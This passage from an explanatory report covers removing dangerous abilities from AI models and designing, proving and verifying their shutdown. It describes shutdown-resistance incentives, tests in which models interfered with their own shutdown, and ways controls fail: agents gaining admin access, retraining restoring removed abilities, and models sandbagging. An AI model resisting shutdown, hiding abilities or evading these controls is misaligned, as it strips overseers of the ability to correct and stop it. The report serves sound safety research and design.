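where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight to discard. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is 40% of the old one plus 6% of the noise. A larger α removes more of the hidden ability but takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted material, for 60–80% of the computing.

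If the same ratio held for the invented service, whose model took 60 days and about $46 million to train, UNDO would take 36 to 48 days and cost $28 million to $37 million. That is too slow to stop an emergency. The operator could suspend the model and replace it with the distilled version weeks later, or add the unlearning step when it was going to distil a smaller model anyway.

That ratio comes from models about 5,000 times smaller than the invented one, if the invented model stores each weight in 16 bits. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a published Google model with about 2 billion parameters. UNDO slowed relearning of both the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original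 training. A large developer could train for longer, but no one has yet shown whether that would close the gap.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A developer can decide in advance where the model will store the dangerous knowledge, instead of searching for it afterwards. In training, each piece of text produces a gradient, a set of small corrections to the weights. If the corrections from dangerous text reach only a reserved group of weights, the developer can later set that group to zero.

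*Gradient Routing* (2024) reports an early test of this idea on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers sent the training updates for 20 words and word fragments related to virology to a small set of reserved units, then removed those units. Even after retraining on virology text, the model's loss was 0.182 higher on WMDP's biology text and only 0.032 higher on general educational text. Assuming the loss is in the usual units, the model was about 20% more uncertain about each next word in the biology text and 3% more uncertain in the general text. The knowledge had clearly collected in the reserved units, but a 20% increase does not mean the model lost all of it.

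Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and compared it with unlearning and with leaving the material out. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each word separately. Training then treated three kinds of text differently:

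- Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights.
- For a tenth of the other text, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- The remaining text trained the whole model in the normal way.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, then measured how much retraining each model needed to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model.

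| How the researchers removed biology | Retraining steps | Biology text used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology and deleting the reserved weights | 350 | 92 million tokens |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) Confinement thus lasted seven times as long as unlearning and just as long as the strictest filtering. The confined model also kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered one, but it needed 5–6% more computing to reach the same general ability. For the invented service, 6% would add about 3.6 days and $2.8 million to the training run.

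Confinement's main attraction is that it also works despite labelling errors, since no developer can label trillions of words correctly. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise, unlabelled biology text also changes mainly those weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller experiment that confined Spanish in a bilingual model. When they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish as it would normally have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

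Those models are tiny, and Shilov and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept. They measured how well a model predicts text, which may not show whether it could help with a dangerous task. They also removed all of biology, whereas the operator in the example wants to keep most of it. Separating weapons-relevant virology from the virology that vaccine researchers need would probably be harder, because the two share so many facts.

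One training run also yields two models, one with the knowledge and one without. A developer could give the full version to vetted researchers and the reduced version to everyone else. Anthropic divides users similarly between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the public version still has the ability, behind safeguards. With confinement, someone would have to steal the full version to get the ability.

### Leaving data out before training

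Filtering the training data can keep a model from learning a capability, so there is nothing to suppress later. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the full text and some without documents related to biological threats.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms typical of the unwanted subject, such as "pathogen", and flagged those that contained enough of them. Around nine documents in ten had too few to need further checking. A small AI classifier then read the flagged documents and discarded those it judged relevant. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that training needed. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, over 8% of the total.

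O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. The filtered models showed no loss of general ability. Retraining them on ordinary Wikipedia text also did not bring the unwanted knowledge back, which matters to anyone who adapts a published model for honest purposes. The same kind of retraining quickly undid circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text.

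The ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $68 at the invented service's price of $2 an hour per chip. A company or government that stole a model could spend a million times as much and prepare better teaching material. The experiment therefore shows that filtering defeats cheap tampering, but gives little evidence about whether it would stop a rich and patient opponent.

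Filtering's second weakness is that a model can use the missing information when it is supplied, without any retraining. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers, and the filtered models did well when given the passage containing each answer. An agent with a search engine could therefore look up much of what its developer left out. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so the two methods work better together, but no combination withstood retraining and supplied passages at the same time. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search engine can find the information, a person could find it too, which limits how much extra help the AI provides.

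The researchers also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones. This did not improve on filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the biothreat questions. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

Filtering can also discard useful text. According to Shilov and colleagues, a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The measured abilities did not suffer, but the tests covered only general abilities, and a vaccine researcher might notice gaps that those tests would not detect.

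### Models built to fail

Two recent designs leave the dangerous knowledge in the model but make the model break when someone tries to use or elicit that knowledge.

Katz, Alon and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor*, exploit the limited range of numbers a computer format can store. In BF16, a common format for AI models, the largest number is about 3.39 × 10^38. If a multiplication gives a bigger result, the computer records infinity, and later steps turn this into an error value that spreads through the rest of the calculation. Depending on the software, the model then stops with an error or repeatedly prints the same meaningless symbol.

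To cause an overflow only on harmful prompts, the researchers first run 500 harmless and 260 harmful prompts through the model and record its internal activity, looking for patterns that only the harmful prompts cause. They then add very large values to one attention head, placed so that they multiply only those patterns. An attention head multiplies two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. A harmful prompt pushes both to around 10^19, and their product overflows. The added values have little effect on a harmless prompt, so the head works almost normally.

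Katz and colleagues tested ten published models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They used four collections of harmful prompts, many designed to get around refusals, and four sets of harmless exam questions. The table averages their results for four of the models.

| Model | Harmful prompts that succeeded, before and after | Harmless questions refused, before and after | Change in exam accuracy |
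|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45% → 8% | 0.5% → 4% | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27% → 4% | 0% → 13% | −5.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.5% → 4.5% | 2% → 3.5% | None |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% → 12% | 0% → 0.5% | None |

On this average, the trapdoor beat all four rival defences on seven of the ten models and tied for best on an eighth. The downside for harmless users varied widely, and the weak result for Llama-3.2-1B shows that operators would have to test the trapdoor on their own models.

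Katz and colleagues also set the trap to respond to a passcode instead of a harmful request, and in one model it perfectly separated prompts with the passcode from those without it. An operator could halt a conversation by inserting the passcode. Despite the name, the trap does not destroy the model. The overflow ends one calculation, and the same weights can answer the next request. The researchers ran one prompt at a time, but a commercial server handles many together, so the operator would need to check that one customer's error does not interrupt the others.

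The trapdoor also makes a model very hard to retrain in the normal way. Every attempt by Katz and colleagues failed at the first step, even with harmless data, because the huge values made the corrections meaningless. This would stop both a thief who did not know about the trapdoor and an honest customer who wanted to adapt the model. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that a thief who did know could find the abnormally large values and remove them. The trapdoor therefore suits a model that stays on the operator's servers better than one whose weights are public.

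Wang and colleagues designed a method called SEAM to protect a model that has been stolen. If someone retrains the model on harmful examples, SEAM is meant to make that retraining ruin the model's general ability. It has no effect when someone sends a harmful prompt.

Let g_a be the gradient of the model's loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of its loss on harmless ones. Training on harmful examples moves the weights a small distance η in the direction −g_a, which changes the loss on harmless examples by about −η(g_a · g_b). The model improves at both if the gradients point the same way, but if they point in opposite directions, the product is negative and each step that makes the model better at harmful tasks makes it worse at harmless ones. SEAM trains the model until the gradients oppose each other. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to predict harmful answers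 badly, so that an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model's harmless abilities.

Wang and colleagues prepared five published models of 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, using 4,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples in 500 training steps. They assumed an attacker who had the weights and could choose the retraining settings. They report that the models stayed largely harmless after mild retraining but collapsed after intensive retraining, becoming useless for any task. Models that were not retrained kept their normal abilities.

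The collapse affects only the copy the attacker is retraining. Anyone who kept the file can load it again and try something else, so SEAM makes theft less rewarding but does not disable the stolen model. Other designs meant to resist retraining have failed once outsiders tested them more widely. Deeb and Roger recovered the knowledge from a model protected by one of them, RepNoise, by trying a larger range of retraining settings. SEAM needs the same independent testing before anyone relies on it.

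### What has to be ready before an emergency

If the operator of the invented service discovers today that its model can help build a weapon, the operator's options depend on decisions it may have made months earlier.

| Method | Preparation needed | What the operator can do on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training or unlearning | Example texts | Retrain briefly, leaving most of the ability in the weights |
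| Unlearning and distillation | Training text and spare computing | Suspend the model and start a run of several weeks |
| Confinement | Reserved weights from the start of training | Set those weights to zero |
| Leaving data out | A filter before training | Train a new model, which takes 60 days |
| Self-Destruct trapdoor | Example prompts and calibration | Change one attention head |
| SEAM | A training run before the weights leave | Nothing about copies already taken |

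Confinement is the fastest thorough response, but it works only against dangers the developer foresaw. Weights reserved for virology don't help if the problem is hacking. An operator without this preparation would do best to suspend the model, or block the dangerous use with a filter, while working on a lasting removal. The operator should also run its own relearning test before deploying the new version, keeping in mind that a capable model might deliberately perform badly.

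All of these methods leave other copies of the old version unchanged, so the operator of the invented service still has to replace or erase all 4,012 of them. Unlearning and distillation alter weights throughout the model, so each server needs a new one-terabyte file, for a total of 2 petabytes. With confinement, each server could instead set the reserved weights to zero in its own copy. In either case, a thief who took the original file last year keeps the full ability.

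An operator could reduce that last risk by combining confinement with cryptographic erasure. If the reserved weights made up 2% of the invented model, roughly the share in the Wikipedia experiment, they would fit in a separate 20-gigabyte file with its own key. Destroying every copy of that key would remove the ability from all stored copies of the model, including stolen ones, and leave the other 98% working. Destroying the key would not help if the thief had copied the reserved weights from a server's memory while the full model was running.

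## Keeping the mechanism out of the AI's reach

An AI can interfere with a soft shutdown only if some step depends on something it can influence. Designers can therefore judge much of the risk from the mechanism's structure, without first knowing the AI's goals. *The Singapore Consensus* distinguishes designing a system to behave well from controlling it after deployment. A shutdown mechanism is a form of control, and people need it most when the design has failed, so it should not rely on the model behaving well.

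### Where a shutdown can depend on the AI

The operator of the invented service would need to check five points.

| What the shutdown depends on | How it could fail | Design answer |
|---|---|---|
| A complete inventory | A copy that nobody listed keeps running | Encrypt the weights and limit outgoing data |
| The stop signal | It passes through computers that the AI's agents can administer | Stop the model by default when permission fails to arrive |
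| The people deciding | They rely on reports that the AI wrote or selected | Keep records that the AI's accounts cannot change |
| A removed ability staying removed | Somebody, or another agent, retrains the model | Put training tools and old weights under separate accounts |
| Other systems stopping too | Another agent restarts the model or continues its work | Include every agent in the order and lock restarts with a separate key |

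No step in the shutdown should need the model's cooperation. *Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of shutdown, separates the AI's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, and counts the system as shut down only when any subagents have stopped as well. If the operator gives agents 30 seconds to save their work, the timer should run outside the agents and end the process when the time is up. Staff should also avoid asking the model to summarise the logs they will use to decide whether to stop it.

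Making the model stop by default, as a dead man's switch does in a licensed chip, protects against a blocked shutdown signal. Each server could unload the model's weights unless a signed permission arrived every ten minutes. As with chip licences, the drawback is false stops. If one renewal in a thousand failed, stopping after a single missed renewal would interrupt the service about 53 times a year. Waiting for three misses in a row would make false stops extremely rare if the failures were independent, but stopping the model could then take up to 30 minutes.

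The accounts and keys that control the shutdown should be separate from those that run the model. Otherwise an agent that gains administrator access, as agents did at OpenAI, may gain control of the shutdown too. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards which look separate can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure or institutions. For example, three independent safeguards that each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing will all fail together one time in a million. If all three depend on one administrator's account, and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that an intruder takes it over, the chance that all three fail is at least one in a hundred.

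Limits on outgoing data make unlisted copies less likely. The operator could send customers' answers through a channel that carries only short texts, and cap all other outgoing traffic at 10 gigabytes a day. Moving out the hypothetical model's one terabyte of weights would then take 100 days, or 25 days for a version compressed to 250 gigabytes. The cap gives monitoring staff time to notice a transfer, but it doesn't affect copies moved out before it was in place.

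Removing an ability needs similar protection, since a little retraining may bring the ability back. An agent that helps with the developer's research may have legitimate access to training tools, so the operator should withdraw that access before relying on the removal. The operator also has to identify the other agents and programs involved, since they may keep running after the model stops.

These measures reduce what an AI can influence, but some dependence will remain as long as people listen to the AI and give it useful work. It therefore also matters whether the AI has any reason to interfere.

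### Why most goals give a reason to avoid being stopped

An AI can resist shutdown without fearing death. Suppose an agent chooses the actions it expects to score highest on some measure of success. It usually cannot raise its score while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on, whether its task is curing a disease or fetching coffee. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would probably score lower on the current measure.

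*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) set out this problem and proposed the term "corrigible" for an AI that cooperates with correction. A corrigible AI tolerates, and preferably helps, people's attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't deceive or manipulate them, and it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. When it changes itself or builds other agents, it preserves people's ability to stop it.

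Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist shutdown but cannot, since an AI more intelligent than people might find a way around limits that seem secure. They also do not want to add penalties for bad behaviour, because the agent would still gain by finding bad behaviour the penalties missed. They looked instead for a measure of success that gives the agent no reason to resist.

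"Corrigibility" describes a model in which an agent acts, people either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent is scored on its normal task (U_N) if nobody presses the button, and on shutting down (U_S) if somebody does. If it expects 100 points from its task and 20 from shutting down, it gains by keeping people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 150, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm them.

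Setting both values to 100 would remove the incentive at first, but a stroke of luck might raise the expected value of the task to 1,000. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method from Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, called utility indifference. It adds a correction to the shutdown score for each possible first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed; a] − E[U_S | button pressed; a]

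Here E means the expected value. In the example with 100 and 20 points, the correction is 80, so the agent expects 100 points whether or not somebody presses the button. It shuts down if somebody does, and it will not give up any points merely to make a press more or less likely.

The method still fails in two ways. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines respond to the shutdown button would take slightly more work. The correction compensates the agent for anything it loses in the shutdown case, so it has no reason to do the extra work. Pressing the button would then stop the agent but might leave its machines running.

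The other failure is that the agent can arrange its own shutdown. The correction makes the agent evaluate its choices as though nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 points for heads and none for tails, so that just watching is worth 5. If the agent builds a device that presses the button on tails, then an unpressed button means heads, so it values this plan at 10. It therefore builds the device and gets shut down whenever the coin lands tails, even though the device has no effect on the coin.

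Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. They also found it hard to define a safe shutdown. An agent that runs on one computer and has barely affected the outside world could save itself to disk and turn off the power. But if an agent is operating construction machinery, stopping at once might endanger people nearby. An operator should therefore add to the shutdown list any machines and programs that the agent controls, along with a safe way to stop each one.

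### The off-switch game

An agent may accept being switched off if it is unsure what people want and thinks they know better than it does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a human and a robot that is trying to benefit the human. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

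Suppose an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10, while switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A human with perfect judgment would allow the action if it were good and stop it if it were bad, so deferring to them has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Now suppose the judge makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. The value of deferring becomes

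0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

Deferring beats acting only if 6 − 10e is more than 2, so e must be below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, deferring is better only if e is below 1 − p. The human must be wrong less often than the robot would be if it went ahead.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
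|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A confident robot therefore has little to gain from deferring, and may not defer even to a fairly reliable human. This is dangerous if the robot is confidently wrong, but it can be reasonable if the human is a poor judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

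A designer could make the robot less certain, but this would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

The original model assumes that the robot learns what the human wants only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might have less reason to keep its off switch. Soares and colleagues see a more basic problem with relying on uncertainty, because the programmers may have made a mistake in the rule the agent uses to learn what people want. For example, an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure which drugs work best, yet still resist anyone who tried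 to stop it from drugging people.

### Thornley's shutdown problem and the replies

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley narrowed the problem to designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains Thornley's main theorem and challenges the use of such results to argue that AI threatens humanity's survival.

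In Thornley's model, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Suppose the chance of a press is then 30%, 10% and 90% respectively, and the agent again expects 100 points if it stays on and 20 if it shuts down. Its expected scores are 76, 92 and 28 points, so it tries to prevent the press. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome of staying on will always try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the outcome of shutting down will press the button. Most of the assumptions are standard conditions of consistent choice. The most disputed one is that the agent cares only about what happens after its choice, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

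Thorstad objects that the model leaves out people's request that the agent shut down. His dog would prefer to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but when told to drop the thing, the dog prefers to drop it. A request can also change what an agent expects. If a warning convinced the agent in the example that staying on carried a 10% chance of losing 2,000 points, staying on would be worth −110, and the agent would prefer to shut down. An agent that respected people's wishes would also care whether it had ignored their request.

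This reply weakens the claim that a capable agent would inevitably resist, but only if the agent believes the warning or cares about the people giving it. Thorstad argues that anyone predicting catastrophe must defend the assumption that the agent does neither. A shutdown mechanism, however, has to work even if that assumption is true.

Thornley proposes designing an agent with no preference between trajectories, or possible courses of events, of different lengths. It would still prefer a good hour of work to a bad one, but would have no preference between an hour and a day. Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested this in 2026 with agents that collect coins in a simple grid and can press a button to make the game last longer. Training rewarded the agents for varying the length of the game and for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had. According to Thorstad, they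 learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up too much useful work. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent would choose the long game and collect 100 coins. An agent that chose each length half the time would average 50.5, yet get a perfect score for usefulness, because the score compares its result for each length only with the best possible result for that length. Operators might accept this loss in a system that could cause a disaster, but probably not in one that schedules deliveries.

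Another response combines gaps in the agent's preferences with uncertainty about what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of a game in which an AI assists a person, and pairs every possible act with an instruction to either shut down or continue. It requires, among other things, that once the person asks for a shutdown, the AI always has a better option than blocking it.

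Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 from the number of goals an AI might learn. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the AI's behaviour in training. In some unfamiliar situations, most of those goals would give the AI a reason to stay on. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because AI systems learn general concepts that carry over to new cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that we can learn little about what an agent will do from what it would do under most variations of its values.

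### The dispute over shutdown tests

In some tests, AI models have interfered with their own shutdown. Researchers disagree about whether this shows a drive to keep running or confusion about conflicting instructions.

Thorstad examines a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and announced a shutdown partway through. A plain instruction to accept shutdown reduced interference with the shutdown to 0% and 2% of trials in two of the three most resistant models, but only to 72% in the third. When the researchers told that model that the instruction took priority over all others, the rate fell to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later ran a similar test on three leading models, and the interference disappeared when they explained more clearly how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

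Thorstad concludes that the study is weak evidence of a catastrophic risk. It used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. The three most resistant models date from 2025, so their results may not apply to newer ones. These are good reasons not to infer a general drive for self-preservation. But the effect of the wording should still concern an operator, because a shutdown that works only when somebody phrases the request correctly depends on the model's cooperation, whatever its reason for refusing.

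### Giving an AI the goal of being shut down

If most goals give an AI a reason to stay on, designers could instead give it the goal of being off. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making shutdown the AI's only final goal and blocking it with obstacles that people remove in return for useful work. For example, if an AI might learn to hack, they would keep its shutdown button in a digital safe. The AI would have to work for access unless it had learned to hack, in which case it would open the safe and switch itself off.

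Goldstein and Robinson claim three advantages for shutdown as a goal. It is easier to define than human welfare, for instance as computing use falling below a set level. An AI can also finish it. An AI with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips can keep checking its count and making spares forever, but one that has shut down cannot take further precautions. The goal also works as a tripwire, because a dangerous new ability leads to a shutdown without anyone having to detect the ability first.

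*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea with two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The AI works in the inner one, and the shutdown button is just outside it but still inside the outer one. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can. They make the inner one deliberately weak, so that any ability close to being dangerous is enough to get out of it. The AI's main goal is to shut down, and its second is to be helpful if it can't.

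If the designers are worried about the AI having unrestricted use of the internet, they could set up a website that triggers the shutdown as soon as the AI visits it. If they fear that the AI could manipulate people, they could provide puzzles that require an understanding of other minds but are easier than manipulating anyone. Solving one would open the inner sandbox, giving the AI a quick way to get what it wants without acting in the outside world.

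Conitzer offers an informal proof that nobody following this plan would ever create a dangerous AI. It needs four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to leave the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test an AI between those two levels before trying a stronger one.
- That AI will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press the button.
- Developers will then stop building stronger AIs.

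Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and uses them to show where the plan could fail. Designers may not foresee every dangerous ability, and a new model may be so much more capable than the last that it exceeds the safe level without a test. People may also be unwilling to stop. After each shutdown, a company could strengthen the inner sandbox to get more work out of its AI, until the AI was dangerous but could no longer reach the button.

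Conitzer also doubts that an AI will pursue the goal as its designers intend. A model trained to complete every task might put off its shutdown until it had finished its secondary work, making large changes to the world on the way. It might create other AI systems to make sure its shutdown had succeeded. Another danger is that people might depend on an AI for years before it finds a way to shut down. He therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

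Soares and colleagues had already objected to giving shutdown too high a value, because an AI might do harm to make people switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers could make misbehaviour an ineffective way for the AI to get shut down. One option is a slow shutdown that cuts the AI's computing power until it is almost off, leaving too little for further manipulation. They also argue that designers can learn from each failure and try again. That is reasonable if the AI misbehaves by producing disturbing pictures, as in their example, but less so if the first failure could kill people.

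Conitzer presents the plan as an addition to other safeguards, which is probably its best use. The operator of the hypothetical service would still need its own way to end the process on every server, in case the AI did not press the button.

### Whether a soft shutdown gives less reason to resist

Leaving the hardware intact makes no difference to an agent that cares only about its task. *Shutdown problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, says that avoiding being halted or suspended is useful for almost any goal. An agent that has to finish a report tonight fails whether the operator suspends it for a week or destroys its servers.

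An agent may have less reason to resist a suspension than a permanent shutdown if it expects to resume in time to finish its task. Suppose it gets 100 points for finishing and can always block a shutdown by giving up 20. Blocking a permanent shutdown is worthwhile because the agent would otherwise lose all 100 points. If it sees a 90% chance of resuming before the deadline, it loses only 10 points on average by accepting a suspension, so blocking isn't worthwhile. A backup model that can finish the job has a similar effect, provided the agent cares about the result and not about doing the work itself. But if the operator intends to change the agent's goal during the suspension, the prospect of restarting gives the agent little reason to cooperate.

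Reversibility also makes it easier for an uncertain agent to defer to people. In the off-switch example, stopping a good action lost all 10 points. Suppose people usually discover the mistake and restart the agent, so that the delayed action is still worth 8 points. The value of deferring is then 6 − 5.2e, where e is the judge's error rate, and deferring beats acting until e reaches about 77%, up from 40%. This assumes that people restart only the actions they were wrong to stop.

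An agent that values its continued existence would have a reason to prefer suspension to weight erasure. But an agent that expects to restart also has something to protect while it is off. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI seeking only a temporary shutdown might first take steps to prevent people from making it permanent.

The operator therefore shouldn't rely on promising to restart the AI to secure its cooperation, especially if the operator may later decide to erase the weights. Suspending every running copy before erasing any weights avoids the problem, because a suspended model can't act on any incentive. The operator then has to guard only against copies it missed and other systems that are still running.

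## Checking that a shutdown works and has been carried out

An operator can sincerely report a shutdown and be wrong, as OpenAI was when its staff missed a running checkpoint. Anyone relying on a shutdown needs evidence that the mechanism will work when used, that the operator has now used it, and that the model is still off. Good evidence for one of these claims may be worthless for another. For example, a successful drill in March does not show that the operator stopped the model in July, and even if an inspection in July confirms that the model is off, somebody could restart it in August.

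| Claim | Main evidence | Who can collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism will work | Drills on the live service | The operator, with outside observers | Staff prepare for the drill, or the system changes afterwards |
| The operator has used it | Power readings, inspections, network records, proofs of erasure | Inspectors, electricity companies, cloud hosts | The evidence covers only machines that somebody declared |
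| The model is still off | Seals, cameras, attestation, surprise visits | Inspectors on site or at a distance | A restart may take less time than the gap between checks |

### Drills

The most direct test of a shutdown mechanism is to use it. In a drill at the invented service, an observer would give the order without telling the staff the time in advance, then time each step until the last server confirmed the shutdown. The observer would also try to bypass the shutdown by sending requests through an old account and rebooting a few servers to see whether they reloaded the model.

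Stopping all 2,000 servers would interrupt every customer, so the operator could begin with 100 and let the others carry the traffic. This partial drill would test the commands and confirmations. Some faults appear only when everything stops, such as a backup model that fails under the full load, so the operator also needs an occasional full drill. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 served as an unplanned full drill, and some customers discovered that they had no adequate substitute.

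A short run of successes proves less than it seems to. If n drills all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% confidence level. After 12 successful monthly drills, that upper limit is 22%. Bringing it below 1% would take 299 drills without a failure. Faults in individual servers show up sooner, because each full drill tests 2,000 of them, but a shared fault, such as an expired certificate for signing the stop command, gets only one test per drill.

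The operator can practise erasure on a decoy, since it cannot practise on the real weights. It could store a terabyte of random data the same way it stores the model and let the normal caching and backup systems copy it for a month. Staff would then try to erase every copy, and an outsider who knew the file's hash would search for any they had missed. To test licensed chips, the authoriser could stop renewing the licences of 100 servers. With 24-hour allowances, any busy chip still computing on the second day would be faulty. The drill for capability removal is the relearning test.

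A drill tests the system only as it is that day, so an operator should repeat the drill after any major change to its servers, accounts or control software, and before restarting a model after an incident. The drill should also end the agents' processes from outside, because an agent that stops when asked in a drill may not do so in an emergency.

### Power and heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so power meters and thermal cameras measure much the same thing. If the operator has unplugged the servers, the readings are easy to interpret.

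A soft shutdown usually leaves the servers on, which makes the last few running copies hard to detect from power consumption. Suppose there are 2,000 servers, each drawing 10 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle. Stopping the model on all of them would cut consumption from 20 megawatts to 4, which any meter would register. But a single server still running the model would add only 8 kilowatts, or 0.2% of the idle total. If the meter was accurate to 1%, five running servers could go unnoticed.

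Once the operator gives the servers other work, a checker can learn almost nothing about the old model from their total power use. The checker could instead look for the power pattern of a particular task, but Scher and Thiergart think a government could easily fake one, for example by accepting 20% slower training to make training look like inference. They suggest that an inspector measure the power while briefly reading the code, to get a reliable record of the approved task's power pattern. Later the inspector needs only the power readings. At the invented service this might not be enough, because the backup model is the same size as the suspended one and could have a very similar pattern.

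Checkers who have no access to the building can still learn from the electricity company how much power it supplies. That figure leaves out power from the site's own generators, so they would also want the fuel records. Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but according to Scher and Thiergart, they are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other.

### Inspectors, cameras and seals

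Inspectors can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with a register and open server cases to look for undeclared drives. Between visits, cameras pointed at the chips can show whether anyone moves or replaces them, and guards from both sides can check what passes through the gates. Nuclear arms treaties have used similar joint monitoring.

Two studies assessed such measures for use in agreements between governments. Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each measure is and how long it would take to develop. Barnett and colleagues rated how ready the technology was in 2025.

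| Measure | Scher and Thiergart | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking who owns AI chips and where they are | High, under a year | High, for tracking shipments |
| Inspecting data centres and counting chips | High, under a year | High |
| Continuous monitoring of a site | High, under two years, for its gates and perimeter | High |
| Seals or packaging that show tampering | High, one to five years | Not rated |
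| Chips that report their own location | High, two to four years, by timing their replies | Low |

The two ratings for location reports are compatible, because a method can be feasible in principle and still lack a working product. A chip proves its identity with a secret key. If someone extracted that key, another chip could use it to answer from the approved building while the original was elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough to resist the most capable governments.

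Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), compared what governments could verify immediately with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. They judged rules about data-centre computations unverifiable at present but verifiable after five years. They judged a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies unverifiable at present and "maybe" verifiable after five years. These judgements deliberately assume difficult conditions, including military secrets and governments determined to cheat. A domestic regulator that can compel a company to give it access should find verification easier.

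Inspectors can already use low-tech methods to establish which machines are in the room and whether they are switched on, but they cannot see which weights are in a chip's memory. A seal on a server would show only that somebody had opened it, and the server could keep running the model with the seal intact.

### Network records

A stopped model sends no answers, so a checker could look for its traffic leaving the building. The operator's own logs are weak evidence, because anyone with administrator access could edit them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a record that the operator could not change afterwards:

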